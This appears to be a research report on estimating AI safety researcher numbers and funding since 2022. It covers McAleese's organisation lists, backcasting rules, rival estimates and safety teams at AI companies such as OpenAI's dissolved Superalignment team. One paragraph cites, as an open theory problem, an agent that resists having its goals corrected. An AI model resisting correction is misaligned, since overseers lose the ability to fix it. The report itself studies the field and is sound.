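# Measuring growth in AI safety funding and researcher headcount after 2022

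## The question and the units it is measured in

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Its technical branch researches ways to make AI systems safe, such as training methods, tests, tools for examining what a model computes, and mathematical proofs. The rest of the field is policy, governance and advocacy. The field has grown quickly since late 2022, though nobody keeps an official count of its people or funding. Mathematical and philosophical work, which made up most of the field a decade ago, may have shrunk since then, or it may only look small because the rest of the field has grown.

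The boundary of the technical field is a choice. Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), defines the field as technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. This definition excludes misuse, policy and strategy. It includes the further training that turns a raw language model into an obedient assistant, which product teams at most large AI companies do routinely. Counting those engineers makes the field much larger and theory's share of it smaller, even though the number of theorists is the same.

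### Prosaic alignment and theory

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. In *My research agenda and work* (2026), Seth Herd divides most alignment research into two broad classes, with many exceptions. Prosaic alignment is research on systems built with current methods, today mostly large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and rational choice are. According to Herd, prosaic researchers assume that the AI that matters will resemble today's, while people in agent foundations assume that nobody knows what it will look like, so they have to solve the problem in general.

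A prosaic researcher can collect human ratings of a model's answers, train the model on them, and measure whether it misleads people less often, but researchers in agent foundations often have no system to test. The reference page *Agent foundations* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, gives the example of an AI with the goal of maximising the number of diamond atoms. If its designers define that goal in terms of classical physics and the AI then learns quantum mechanics, nothing in its new model of the world corresponds to "diamond atom", so it may end up with no goal. Fixing this requires a rule for carrying a goal over from one model of the world to the next. Another problem on the page is whether some natural design for an agent would let people correct its goals without the agent either resisting correction or trying to bring it about.

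Alex Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) distinguishes agent foundations from experimental science, where observations test a theory, and from ordinary mathematics, where the axioms need not describe anything real. This complicates counting researchers by their papers. Arb Research concedes that its survey mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about.

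Theory can be defined narrowly, as agent foundations, or broadly, as theoretical alignment work, which also includes other mainly mathematical research done for the sake of alignment. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 as Sequent, works on or hopes to work on several areas of this broader kind. One is complexity theory, which bears on schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can supervise them. Another is learning theory. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes its aim as understanding how the course of training shapes a model's behaviour in new settings. Resolution also lists heuristic arguments, which include methods for estimating how likely a model is to do something very rare, and game theory, under which it places agent foundations.

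These researchers hope for an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Resolution aims to prove this under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to move actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can. It does not expect to prove it for neural networks as they are.

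"Prosaic" describes the system under study and "theoretical" describes the method, so some work is both, such as a theorem about how neural networks learn. Herd's own work, in which he reasons about how language models will develop before anyone has built those systems, fits neither of his classes well. Anyone estimating theory's share has to decide how to classify cases like these, and the trend may differ between the broad and narrow definitions.

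### Why late 2022 is the dividing line

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *What just happened?* (2026), a history of alignment research, former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher Richard Ngo ranks the launch among the events that most accelerated AI and credits it with drawing many billions of dollars into AI as a whole. The testimony about safety is more modest. *AI in 2025*, a talk given at the research nonprofit FAR.AI's own workshop, dates the first of its Alignment Workshops to a few months after the launch and reports an explosion of interest since. More than 300 people came to the one in December 2025. This is an organiser's impression, and workshop attendance doesn't measure staff numbers, but it does place the change in the period after 2022.

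However, 2022 is a flawed baseline. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began its AI safety grants in 2015, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Ngo dates the turn towards empirical, prosaic work to roughly the same time, around the founding of OpenAI. If he is right, theory's share was probably falling well before ChatGPT, and a comparison that starts in 2022 would miss the earlier part of the decline. The years since 2022 are also not a single period. If theory lost ground in 2022–2024 and recovered it in 2025–2026, comparing the first year with the last would show no change.

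### What the two sides hold

Some people in the field think that language-model safety drew researchers and money away from theory. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) explains how this could happen using two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem (how to get an AI to reveal what it knows), correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy-related work. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some small results, and carries on. Funders can see Bob's results but cannot easily see whether they matter, so they keep paying him. If this happens across the whole field, most of it ends up working on the easier problems. *A rocket interpretability analogy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is also a social pull, because people who study or steer existing models are more likely to be wealthy, confident and part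 of a growing coalition than those who expect to need a great deal of careful philosophy and mathematics.

Others hold that the boom brought in people and money that theory would never have had. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues for growth in general, on the grounds that most able people are outside the field, so outreach should produce more research agendas, and that funders can protect quality by setting a high bar for grants. In a review appended to Wentworth's essay, a reader objects that the field grows every year, including many agent foundations approaches.

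Wentworth's mechanism is plausible, but it is weaker evidence about theory than it appears. Bob works on debate, which Resolution counts among the subjects of alignment theory. Wentworth distinguishes hard problems from easy ones, and he says that theorists are not the only people who make progress on the hard ones. The mechanism also doesn't depend on ChatGPT.

The effect of this growth on theory depends largely on whether the same people and money could have gone to theory instead. If an engineer who runs large experiments would never have written proofs, her arrival takes nothing away from theory. The same is true of a donation from someone who took up AI safety because of ChatGPT and would otherwise have given to something else. Competition is more likely over experienced researchers, who are scarce. Resolution acknowledges that this shortage already limits how much money funders can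 put to use, and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse.

The counts can't show whether theory deserves more than it gets. In the comments on an earlier post in Ngo's series, an early contributor to agent foundations calls the field extremely enjoyable mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems now being developed. Another commenter objects that hardly anyone has seriously tried to build a physics-like theory of intelligence.

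### Three senses of loss

An absolute loss means theory has fewer people or less money than before. A relative loss means it has a smaller share of the field's people or money than before, even if the amount grew. A counterfactual loss means it has fewer people or less money than it would have had without the language-model boom.

Simple arithmetic connects the first two. Let N be the field's total in a given year, s theory's share of it, and T the amount that theory has. Then

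T = s × N

and, dividing a later year (2) by an earlier one (1),

T2/T1 = (s2/s1) × (N2/N1).

Theory shrinks in absolute terms when the left-hand side is below 1. In a growing field, this happens only if theory's share falls by a larger factor than the field grows.

Suppose a field has 300 people, 10% of whom (30) work on theory, and then doubles to 600. The totals are round numbers close to published estimates for 2022 and 2025, but the shares are invented.

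| Theory's share in the later year | People in theory | Change from 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 36 | 6 more |
| 5% | 30 | none |
| 3% | 18 | 12 fewer |

Every row shows a relative loss, but only the last shows an absolute one. In a field of 600 people, misclassifying 12 borderline researchers could lead a survey to put theory at 6% when the true share is 4%, and so to show that theory grew when it had shrunk.

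The reader who told Wentworth that agent foundations keeps growing was denying that it had shrunk in absolute terms. Wentworth's complaint is about what most of the field works on, which is closer to a claim about shares. They can both be right, because agent foundations can grow while its share of the field falls.

Totals also hide movement between research areas. The number of theorists stays at 30 if all 300 newcomers go into language-model work and no theorist leaves, but also if ten theorists leave for language-model work and ten newcomers replace them. The boom drew theorists away only in the second case, and telling the two cases apart requires following individual careers.

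Counterfactual loss is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the boom. Suppose, again with invented figures, that theory grew from 30 people to 36. If it would have reached 45 without the boom, it lost nine people, but if it would have fallen to 25, it gained eleven. An analyst can extend the trend from before 2022 or ask researchers and funders what they would have done, but both methods rely on a guess about what would have happened.

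### People, money and time

Headcount is the number of people, while a full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work for a year. A professor who gives a quarter of her time to alignment therefore adds one to the headcount and 0.25 to the FTE. Forethought, a research nonprofit that is not a technical safety group, budgeted $4.1 million for 12.93 FTE in 2026, or $5.1 million for 16.02 FTE if it could expand (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). Both work out at a little under $320,000 per FTE, including programme costs and overheads. This rate can be used to estimate other groups' staff numbers from their budgets only where costs are similar.

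Theorists and other researchers often differ in cost per person, so theory's share of the people can differ from its share of the money. If 30 theorists cost $200,000 each and the other 570 people in the field cost $400,000 each because their experiments need computing power, theory has 5% of the people and about 2.6% of the money. The gap may not last, because Resolution plans to spend heavily on computing for partly automated mathematics and to pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally do.

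Headcount is the number of staff in post on a given date, while a budget is an amount of money for a period, usually a year. A hiring plan is a target and should not be counted as either. For example, Resolution aimed at launch to have 40–80 full-time-equivalent staff two years later, and that figure should not be included in a count of staff for 2026.

Money committed also differs from money spent. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the 2026 grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Neither figure is annual. If the base were spread evenly over four years (an invented schedule), it would come to $27 million a year, about a sixth of the $160 million total. The base also includes a small budget for regranting, or passing on money received from another funder, so adding Resolution's own grants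 to Coefficient Giving's would count that money twice.

A nominal amount is stated in the dollars of its own year, while an inflation-adjusted amount is converted to the prices of one chosen year. If a group's budget rose from $10 million to $11 million while prices rose 15%, the later budget is worth about $9.6 million in the earlier year's dollars, a fall of more than 4%. If salaries in the field have risen faster than prices in general, even the adjusted figure overstates how many researchers the group can hire.

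Coverage is the fraction of the actual people or money that a count includes. If a list includes 150 of 300 people in one year and 450 of 600 in a later one, the field appears to triple when it has only doubled. A backcast is an estimate for a past year based on present data, such as the founding dates and current staff of today's organisations. It tends to miss groups that have closed, and it can count staff that a young group had not yet hired.

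The evidence comes from six kinds of record: lists of organisations with staff estimates, information on safety teams inside AI companies, philanthropic funders' grant databases, the budgets of government safety institutes, surveys that estimate how many people work on each research agenda, and the histories of the theoretical groups.

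## Counts of researchers from lists of organisations

The most widely quoted figures for the size of the field come from Stephen McAleese, a software engineer. He has twice listed every AI safety organisation he could find, estimated how many people work at each, and added up the results. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives a total of about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs).

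McAleese changed his list of organisations between the two counts, and he also changed his rule for filling in past years. Both changes affect the growth rate a good deal. Without adjusting for them, the technical workforce doubled in three years and the non-technical workforce grew fivefold.

### The 2022 count

In 2022, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which leaves out subjects such as biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars. He included engineers and analysts as well as scientists in his count of researchers, which he measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

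For each organisation he used up to four kinds of evidence. The best was a web page naming the organisation's researchers. If there wasn't one, he asked people who worked there, counted the people named on its safety publications, or used LinkedIn's staff numbers. He gave each row an estimate, a lower and an upper bound, and a note of how confident he was. The technical rows add up to 277, with a range of 99 to 558, and he rounded the total to 300.

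That range is wider than it needs to be, because McAleese added all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds, which is right only if every row's estimate is off in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be roughly 200 to 375. Some of the errors are surely correlated, since a broader definition of safety research would raise the count in every row.

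The largest row is an "Other" category of 80 independent researchers, students and trainees. McAleese originally used a figure for authors on the Alignment Forum, until a reader pointed out that about half of that year's top authors worked at organisations already on the list. He then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and found about 80 who weren't counted in any other row. His growth table still has the old figure of 50, which suggests that correcting the double count raised the total.

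His result was high for its time. The earlier estimates he collected include about 50 people working full-time on technical safety in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021, and between 100 and 200 in 2022. These estimates are rough, but people made them at or near the time, so they are useful for checking later reconstructions.

### The 2025 list

For the second count, McAleese searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gave him further data. McAleese estimated staff numbers from each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, its publications and the people associated with it. He called the final number for each row "an intuitive guess". For the large AI companies, he used research agendas and papers, and counted only teams that work on safety full-time.

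The new table has no ranges, confidence notes or "Other" row, though two researchers, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, have their own rows. McAleese has since said that he might add an "Other" row. Without it, the 2025 total leaves out most of a group that made up 29% of the 2022 total. The list is otherwise broader than before. It includes several companies that sell AI security and some work on misuse, which Arb Research excludes from its definition of the technical field.

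The total depends heavily on a few guesses. Six organisations (the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind, Apart Research and Goodfire) account for 210 FTEs, more than a third of the field.

The table also puts each organisation in a single category, even if its staff do several kinds of work. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs, for example, are listed under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table therefore can't show how many theorists there are, only how many people work at theoretical organisations.

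### Why there are two totals for 2025

Two figures are cited for active technical staff in 2025, 604 and 620. They differ because of Apart Research, which the original table listed twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A reader asked whether the two rows stood for core staff and hackathon volunteers. McAleese replied that the second row was a mistake and that he would remove the duplicate. The corrected table lists Apart Research once, with 30 FTEs.

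The corrected table adds up to 629 FTEs. Three organisations with 25 FTEs between them have a closing date of 2024, and subtracting those leaves 604, as McAleese states. With both Apart rows included, the table adds up to 649 FTEs, or 624 at active organisations. Both totals are four higher than the 645 and 620 he first published, so the original had a small addition error as well as the duplicate. The foot of the corrected table still shows 645. McAleese's text gives 70 organisations, of which 67 are active, but the table has 69 rows, of which 66 are active.

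These errors have little effect on the 2025 total. The duplicate affects the growth estimate more, because Apart Research has a founding date of 2022, so both of its rows also inflate the reconstructed figure for that year. McAleese put Apart's staff at four in his 2022 count.

### Filling in the past

McAleese wanted to plot the field's growth year by year, but he only had each organisation's present size, so he had to assume the earlier sizes. In 2022 he assumed that every organisation had grown linearly from zero staff at its founding to its present size. In 2025 he made the simpler assumption that each organisation had been its present size since its founding, so he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded.

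A reader who was around in 2015 objected that the resulting estimate of about 50 people that year was too high, and said he would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed and attributed the overestimate to the constant-size rule. He suggested that assuming linear growth from one person might be more realistic, though it would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

Under the constant-size rule, no organisation ever grows. The field changes only when an organisation opens or closes. In the corrected table, the organisations active in 2022 have 386 FTEs. By 2025 three of them had closed, taking away 25 FTEs, and 30 new ones had opened, adding 243:

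386 − 25 + 243 = 604.

This works out at 16% a year. Growth to the same total from McAleese's 2022 estimate of 300 is 26% a year.

| Figure for 2022 | Figure for 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 386 (backcast, corrected table) | 604 | 16% |
| 406 (backcast, both Apart rows) | 620 | 15% |
| 300 (estimated in 2022) | 604 | 26% |
| 300 (estimated in 2022) | 620 | 27% |

The duplicate row moves the answer by about one percentage point. The choice of starting figure moves it by ten or more.

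Both starting figures, 300 and 386, are flawed. The 300 comes from a different list than the 2025 count. Twenty of the groups in the 2025 table were already open in 2022 but had no row in that year's technical table. They now have 143 FTEs, so part of the apparent growth comes from better coverage. The missing "Other" row has the opposite effect, because it leaves people out of the later count who were in the earlier one. The 386 avoids this problem because it comes from a single list, but calculating it requires assuming that Anthropic had as many safety researchers in 2022 as in 2025.

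One way to test how much the assumption matters is to apply the alternative rule to the same table. Under this rule, each organisation's headcount grows linearly from one at its founding to its listed size in 2025 (or in the year it closed).

| Rule for past sizes | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year, 2020–2022 | Growth per year, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present size in every year | 154 | 386 | 604 | 58% | 16% |
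| Straight line from one person | 80 | 158 | 604 | 41% | 56% |

The two rules lead to opposite conclusions about growth after ChatGPT's release. Growth slowed sharply after 2022 if organisations were always their present size, but sped up if they grew linearly. Both rows use the same organisations, founding dates and present staff numbers, so the table alone can't show which conclusion is right.

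Estimates from the time help a little to choose between the two reconstructions. The figure of about 50 people in 2020 is much closer to the straight line's 80 than to the constant-size rule's 154. But the straight line is clearly too low for 2022. It assigns one person to each organisation that opened that year, whereas McAleese found about ten each at three of them (the Center for AI Safety, the Fund for Alignment Research and Conjecture) within months of opening. His total of 277 for 2022 is almost exactly halfway between the two reconstructions.

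Another check is to follow the same groups from one count to the next. Sixteen groups are recognisably on both lists and were still open in 2025. Their combined staff rose from 164 to 215, or about 9% a year. Anthropic and Apart Research account for all of the net increase, and the other fourteen groups total 145 FTEs in both years. This fits the constant-size rule better than one might expect. However, some of the fourteen changed a lot individually. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, falls from 25 to 10. It is hard to tell how many of these changes are real rather than one guess replacing another.

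Annual growth since 2022 has probably been more than 16% and less than 56%. The 26% calculated from the two published totals is a reasonable middle figure, though partly because its errors offset each other.

McAleese's own headline growth rates are 21% a year for technical FTEs and 24% for technical organisations. He fitted exponential curves to data for 2010 to 2025, so the rates mostly describe the period before ChatGPT. The constant-size rule also inflates FTE counts in the early years, which lowers the FTE growth rate. One reader compared the 21% with growth of perhaps 30–40% a year in the workforce that makes AI more capable, and inferred that safety was falling behind. That may be true, but the rule alone could account for much of the gap.

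The constant-size figures rise by 71% in 2021, 46% in 2022, 35% in 2023, 11% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. McAleese attributes the flattening in 2025 to counting in September, before some of that year's new organisations had opened. Young organisations are also harder to find than established ones, which would lower the figure for 2024 as well. The slowdown in these figures is therefore not evidence that the boom was over.

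McAleese's 2025 count is a poor test of the growth model he fitted in 2022, because he changed his list of organisations in between. The model had researchers growing by 28% a year and organisations by 14%. He reports that it predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he then counted. But he had fitted it to a table that adds up to only 237 people, because the table still contained some figures from before his readers' corrections. Growth of 28% a year from his headline figure of 300 would have given 629, about 4% above the 2025 count.

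The starting total also determines how far theory's share must fall before the number of theorists falls. If the technical field grew from 386 to 604, the number of theorists fell if theory's share dropped by more than 36%. If the field grew from 300, the share would have to drop by more than half, and if it grew from 158, by about three quarters. Even someone who knew theory's exact share in both years could therefore be wrong about whether the number of theorists fell if they used the wrong starting total.

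### The non-technical count

The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is much less certain than the doubling of technical staff. In 2022 McAleese counted 86 non-technical staff, with a range of 41 to 203, and rounded this up to 100. His 2025 text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but the table beneath it lists 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.

Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of those 489, more than three times the number he counted that year. Some of them may have grown, and his figure for the Centre for the Governance of AI rose from 10 to 40. But he also added institutions that were open in 2022 and missing from the earlier list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each. In 2022 his readers had pushed him to count fewer people. One argued that only about 55 people at the listed organisations really did non-technical safety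 research, and McAleese cut several rows in response.

The constant-size rule gives growth of about 18% a year in non-technical staff between 2022 and 2025, while the two headline figures, 100 and 500, give 71%. A large part of the difference must come from where McAleese drew the boundary. He also reports growth of about 30% a year from a straight-line fit, but a single annual percentage doesn't describe a straight line well, because adding the same number of people every year produces a falling percentage growth rate.

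The number of researchers who use the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar is a better sign of growth because it doesn't depend on guesses about staff numbers. McAleese found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose their own tags, so some of the newcomers may have relabelled work they were already doing, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

### How many people the list misses

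One of McAleese's readers noticed that his estimates for past years had gone up. In 2022 he put the technical field of 2016 at fewer than 50 people, and in 2025 he put it at more than 100. The reader suggested that each time McAleese updates the list, he discovers people who had been doing safety work for years. If that pattern holds, the present list is also missing people. Extrapolating from past revisions, the reader suggested that the true total was 50–100% higher than the 2025 count, or between about 900 and 1,200.

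McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his rule for estimating past years. The change of rule explains nearly all of the difference between the estimates for 2016. Under the old rule, which assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero, the 2022 and 2025 tables both give about 25 people for that year.

The reader's conclusion may still be roughly right. Twenty groups that were open in 2022 but had no row of their own in the 2022 list account for 143 of the 386 FTEs in the backcast for that year. If the 2025 list misses groups at the same rate, the true total for 2025 is about 960, which is within the reader's range. This is probably an overestimate, because the "Other" row already counted some of those groups' members in 2022. It also assumes that McAleese's second search was no more thorough than his first, although he had better tools and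 more help the second time.

Another criticism, from a researcher at one of the listed academic centres, was that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, although much safety work happens elsewhere. McAleese agreed and described the count as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends part of the week on ordinary performance tests and part on new alignment methods. His total excludes such people, as well as academics who work on safety full-time without using the label.

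The objection is strongest for universities. In 2024, McAleese told Vaipan, an Effective Altruism Forum user who had asked him a question, that he suspected academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations, and that the true number could be much higher than his model implied. If he is right, the lists understate growth as well as size. The critic also pointed to missing Chinese groups. Only one of the 69 entries in the technical table, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, is in China.

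There is also some overcounting, because not everyone at an AI safety organisation works on AI safety, and some of the non-technical institutions cover a wide range of subjects. McAleese guessed what fraction of those institutions' staff to include and has conceded that some of his guesses were too high. For the technical field, though, overcounting seems unlikely to outweigh the missing academics.

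### Rival estimates

The best evidence on how much academia matters comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, its researcher Hilton (2023) combined three estimates and concluded that about 400 people worked directly on reducing this risk, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research.

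| Hilton's method | Technical FTEs (mean) | Governance and strategy FTEs (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 | 151 |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, including a share of academic research | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 list, slightly reclassified | 267 | 81 |

The method that includes a share of academic research gives more than twice as many technical researchers as McAleese's list. Its estimate is also by far the least certain, with an interval from 125 to 1,848, because it depends on a guess about what fraction of academic work is relevant. In a discipline as large as computer science, a small change in that fraction adds or removes hundreds of people.

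Hilton combined the three estimates using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which gives a high outlier less weight than an ordinary average does. For technical staff, the result is about 312, whereas an ordinary average would be 348. This is close to McAleese's 300 but doesn't independently confirm it, because his list supplied one of the three estimates.

On 19 December 2022, Hilton raised the total on his page from 300 to 400. He explained that he had revised the estimate and that the change did not reflect a notable increase in researchers. A plot of the organisation's published figures would therefore misleadingly show the field growing by a third in the month after ChatGPT came out. He separately estimated that around 800 people worked in supporting roles, but the interval runs from 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is almost uninformative.

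More recent estimates are higher but come with less explanation. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100 and suggests that it may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them on the danger of AI systems seeking power. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* puts the number working on the narrower subject of AI alignment and control at probably around 1,000. That is about two thirds more than McAleese's 604, which fits the suggestion that he missed a substantial minority of the technical field.

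Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gave a higher estimate. Asked how many people work on misalignment, he said he was fairly confident, from knowing the organisations, that it was thousands rather than tens of thousands. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction), but that these had not been published. None of the three figures comes with a table that others could check, so McAleese's count, despite its faults, is still more useful for studying change over time.

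Nobody appears to have published a full recount in 2026, so McAleese's September 2025 table is the latest. It predates the launch of Resolution and its $160 million grant for alignment theory. The lists provide evidence about the years up to 2025, but they can't show whether the number of theory researchers recovered afterwards. They are also least reliable for the largest AI companies, where several readers thought McAleese's figures were too low and where much of the hiring since ChatGPT may have happened.

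## Safety staff and spending inside AI companies

Large AI companies rarely say how many safety researchers they employ, even when asked. The most direct attempt to find out is the survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies on their safety practices. The institute asked each company to list its technical safety teams, describe their work, and give the approximate number of researchers and engineers on each, in full-time equivalents. It told them to count each person once and to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing chatbot misuse, from forward-looking research. Full answers would have settled most disputes about the size of these teams.

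In the survey, OpenAI named eight subteams and projects but gave no staff numbers. Anthropic cited its work on alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous abilities, also without numbers. Meta named two teams. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), xAI was one of four companies that did not respond at all.

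Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting "10+" people at its Safety Center. It had reported 20–30 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months earlier. The two figures don't show that its safety staff halved, because the earlier one covered three teams, including the one for post-training (further training of a raw language model), while the later one covered only product safety.

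Data are even scarcer for the years before ChatGPT. xAI did not exist until 2023, and there is no estimate of Meta's safety staff from that time. For Anthropic, McAleese's two lists give an outsider's guesses of 15 FTEs in 2022 and 40 in 2025, which imply growth of about 39% a year.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's reorganisations are better documented than its staff numbers. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to align AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had about 30 people, according to an outside guess from that year.

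OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, complained that OpenAI gave its computing power and other resources to product teams, and left for Anthropic, according to a chronology by the Chinese technology writer 苗 (2026), *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that August that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) had left. If that group was roughly the same as Superalignment's 30 people, about 15 remained.

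Some of these departures did not shrink the field. Fortune (2024) described Leike as moving to Anthropic to do basically the same job. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy team, later made the same move. Part of Anthropic's growth therefore consists of people who left OpenAI.

In September 2024 OpenAI formed a smaller group, Mission Alignment, under its long-serving safety researcher Joshua Achiam. 苗 treats this group as Superalignment's successor, though Arb Research found no named successor in its 2025 survey. OpenAI also dissolved Mission Alignment in February 2026 and moved its six members into research and product teams. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, then placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the former head of alignment, who became vice-president for research and safety. Chen said this would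 involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and releases.

A reorganisation can change a count of safety teams or staff without anyone joining or leaving the company. When OpenAI moved the six members of Mission Alignment to other teams, it lost a safety team, but it could have lost anywhere from zero to six safety staff, depending on how many switched to making products. An outsider can't work out that number by counting teams.

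The choice of what to count matters even more for figures after 2023. Each of the later figures below is a defensible count of the people at OpenAI who work on safety.

| Later figure for OpenAI | Whom it covers | Change from 30 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Mission Alignment, before OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 | 80% fewer |
| 15 | Full-time safety teams, in McAleese's September 2025 list | 50% fewer |
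| About 200 | Safety staff in a newspaper columnist's March 2026 count | Nearly seven times as many |

The middle row best matches the kind of research Superalignment did, and it agrees with the former researcher's account of 2024. That agreement carries some weight because McAleese worked mainly from research agendas and papers. It suggests that OpenAI had fewer people working on long-term alignment in 2025 than in 2023, even if its total safety staff had grown. But the figures for both years are guesses, and an error of a few people in each would change the size of the fall considerably.

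### Outside counts of the whole industry

The figure of 200 comes from the best-known outside count, by the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She called her figures a rough estimate. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a news-site summary of her column, gives a total of about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI has about 200 of the 373 and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

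Mentat notes that Olson did not disclose how she counted or define a safety role. Alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, content moderation and policy are different jobs, and her total could include any of them. The number still indicates scale, because a journalist looking for safety staff across four companies would be unlikely to find fewer than 400 if several thousand people there had "safety" in their job descriptions.

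McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 FTEs at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, for a total of 85. Olson's total for the same three companies six months later is about 370, more than four times as many. Hiring could explain a small part of the difference, but most of it must come from whom each of them counted, since McAleese included only teams that work full-time on technical safety.

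Arb Research's 2025 survey puts safety teams at under 5% of all staff at Anthropic, under 3% at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, under 2% at Meta and under 1% at xAI. These are upper limits, so they can't show growth. A company whose share rose from 1% to 2.5% would be listed as "under 3%" in both years. The limit is almost useless for estimating the size of Meta's safety teams, because Meta employs tens of thousands of people, most of whom have nothing to do with AI. For a company with 50,000 employees, 2% would be 1,000 people.

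The percentages are also hard to reconcile with Olson's count. If 200 people were less than 3% of OpenAI's staff, the company would have more than 6,600 employees. That would leave fewer than 4,500 of her 11,000 for Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined, which seems too few. Either she used a broader definition of safety than Arb Research did, or one of the two estimates is wrong.

Safety staff can also fall as a percentage of a company's workforce without falling in number. According to Mentat, news came out three days after Olson's column that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during 2026. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall by almost half.

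### Where safety work ends and product work begins

The narrowest reasonable definition of a company's safety staff includes people who research alignment and interpretability. A broader one adds people who test models for dangerous abilities and people who stop users from misusing them. Even broader definitions also include people who work on content moderation and post-training.

The number of safety staff counted at Anthropic depends on how broadly safety work is defined. Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams there. Some, such as those for interpretability and for "stress-testing" alignment methods, belong in any count. Others work on safeguards, trust and safety, the effects of AI on society, and the welfare of the models themselves. A count limited to alignment research would exclude most of this second group, but all of it would belong in a count of everyone whose job is to prevent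 harm. Google DeepMind's mitigations team does a similar mix of work, handling banned accounts and refusal training as well as defences against users who try to get round a model's rules.

A quoted figure of 80 safety staff at OpenAI included people who worked on content filtering, whereas the guess for Superalignment was 30. A company may reasonably call content filtering safety work, but people who build filters for violent text are not usually researching how to control systems smarter than humans.

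Keeping to one definition over time removes the worst errors, but the growth rate still depends on which definition is used. In an invented example, a company starts with 20 alignment researchers and 60 people working on misuse, and later has 30 and 170. Its alignment staff have grown by 50% and its total safety staff by 150%. Both rates are correct, but the broader one mostly reflects the company's need to police a product with more users, which is a direct result of ChatGPT's success and has little to do with interest in alignment.

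Post-training raises the same problem on a larger scale. It uses methods that alignment researchers developed, and it makes models follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests, but it also makes them more useful and easier to sell. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that more than 1,000 FTEs did this work, mainly on post-training teams at the large companies, and labelled it a "non-agenda". The following year's edition, from Arb Research, put the number at more than 500 "in some sense".

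The drop of 500 presumably reflects a change in the reviewers' judgement of how much post-training should count, not a loss of people. Post-training had become more important to the companies in the meantime, and both figures are loose lower limits, so the true number could have been 1,200 in both years. Adding the figures to McAleese's totals would give a technical field of about 1,580 people in 2024 and 1,100 in 2025, a fall of 30%, whereas his totals alone show growth of 4%.

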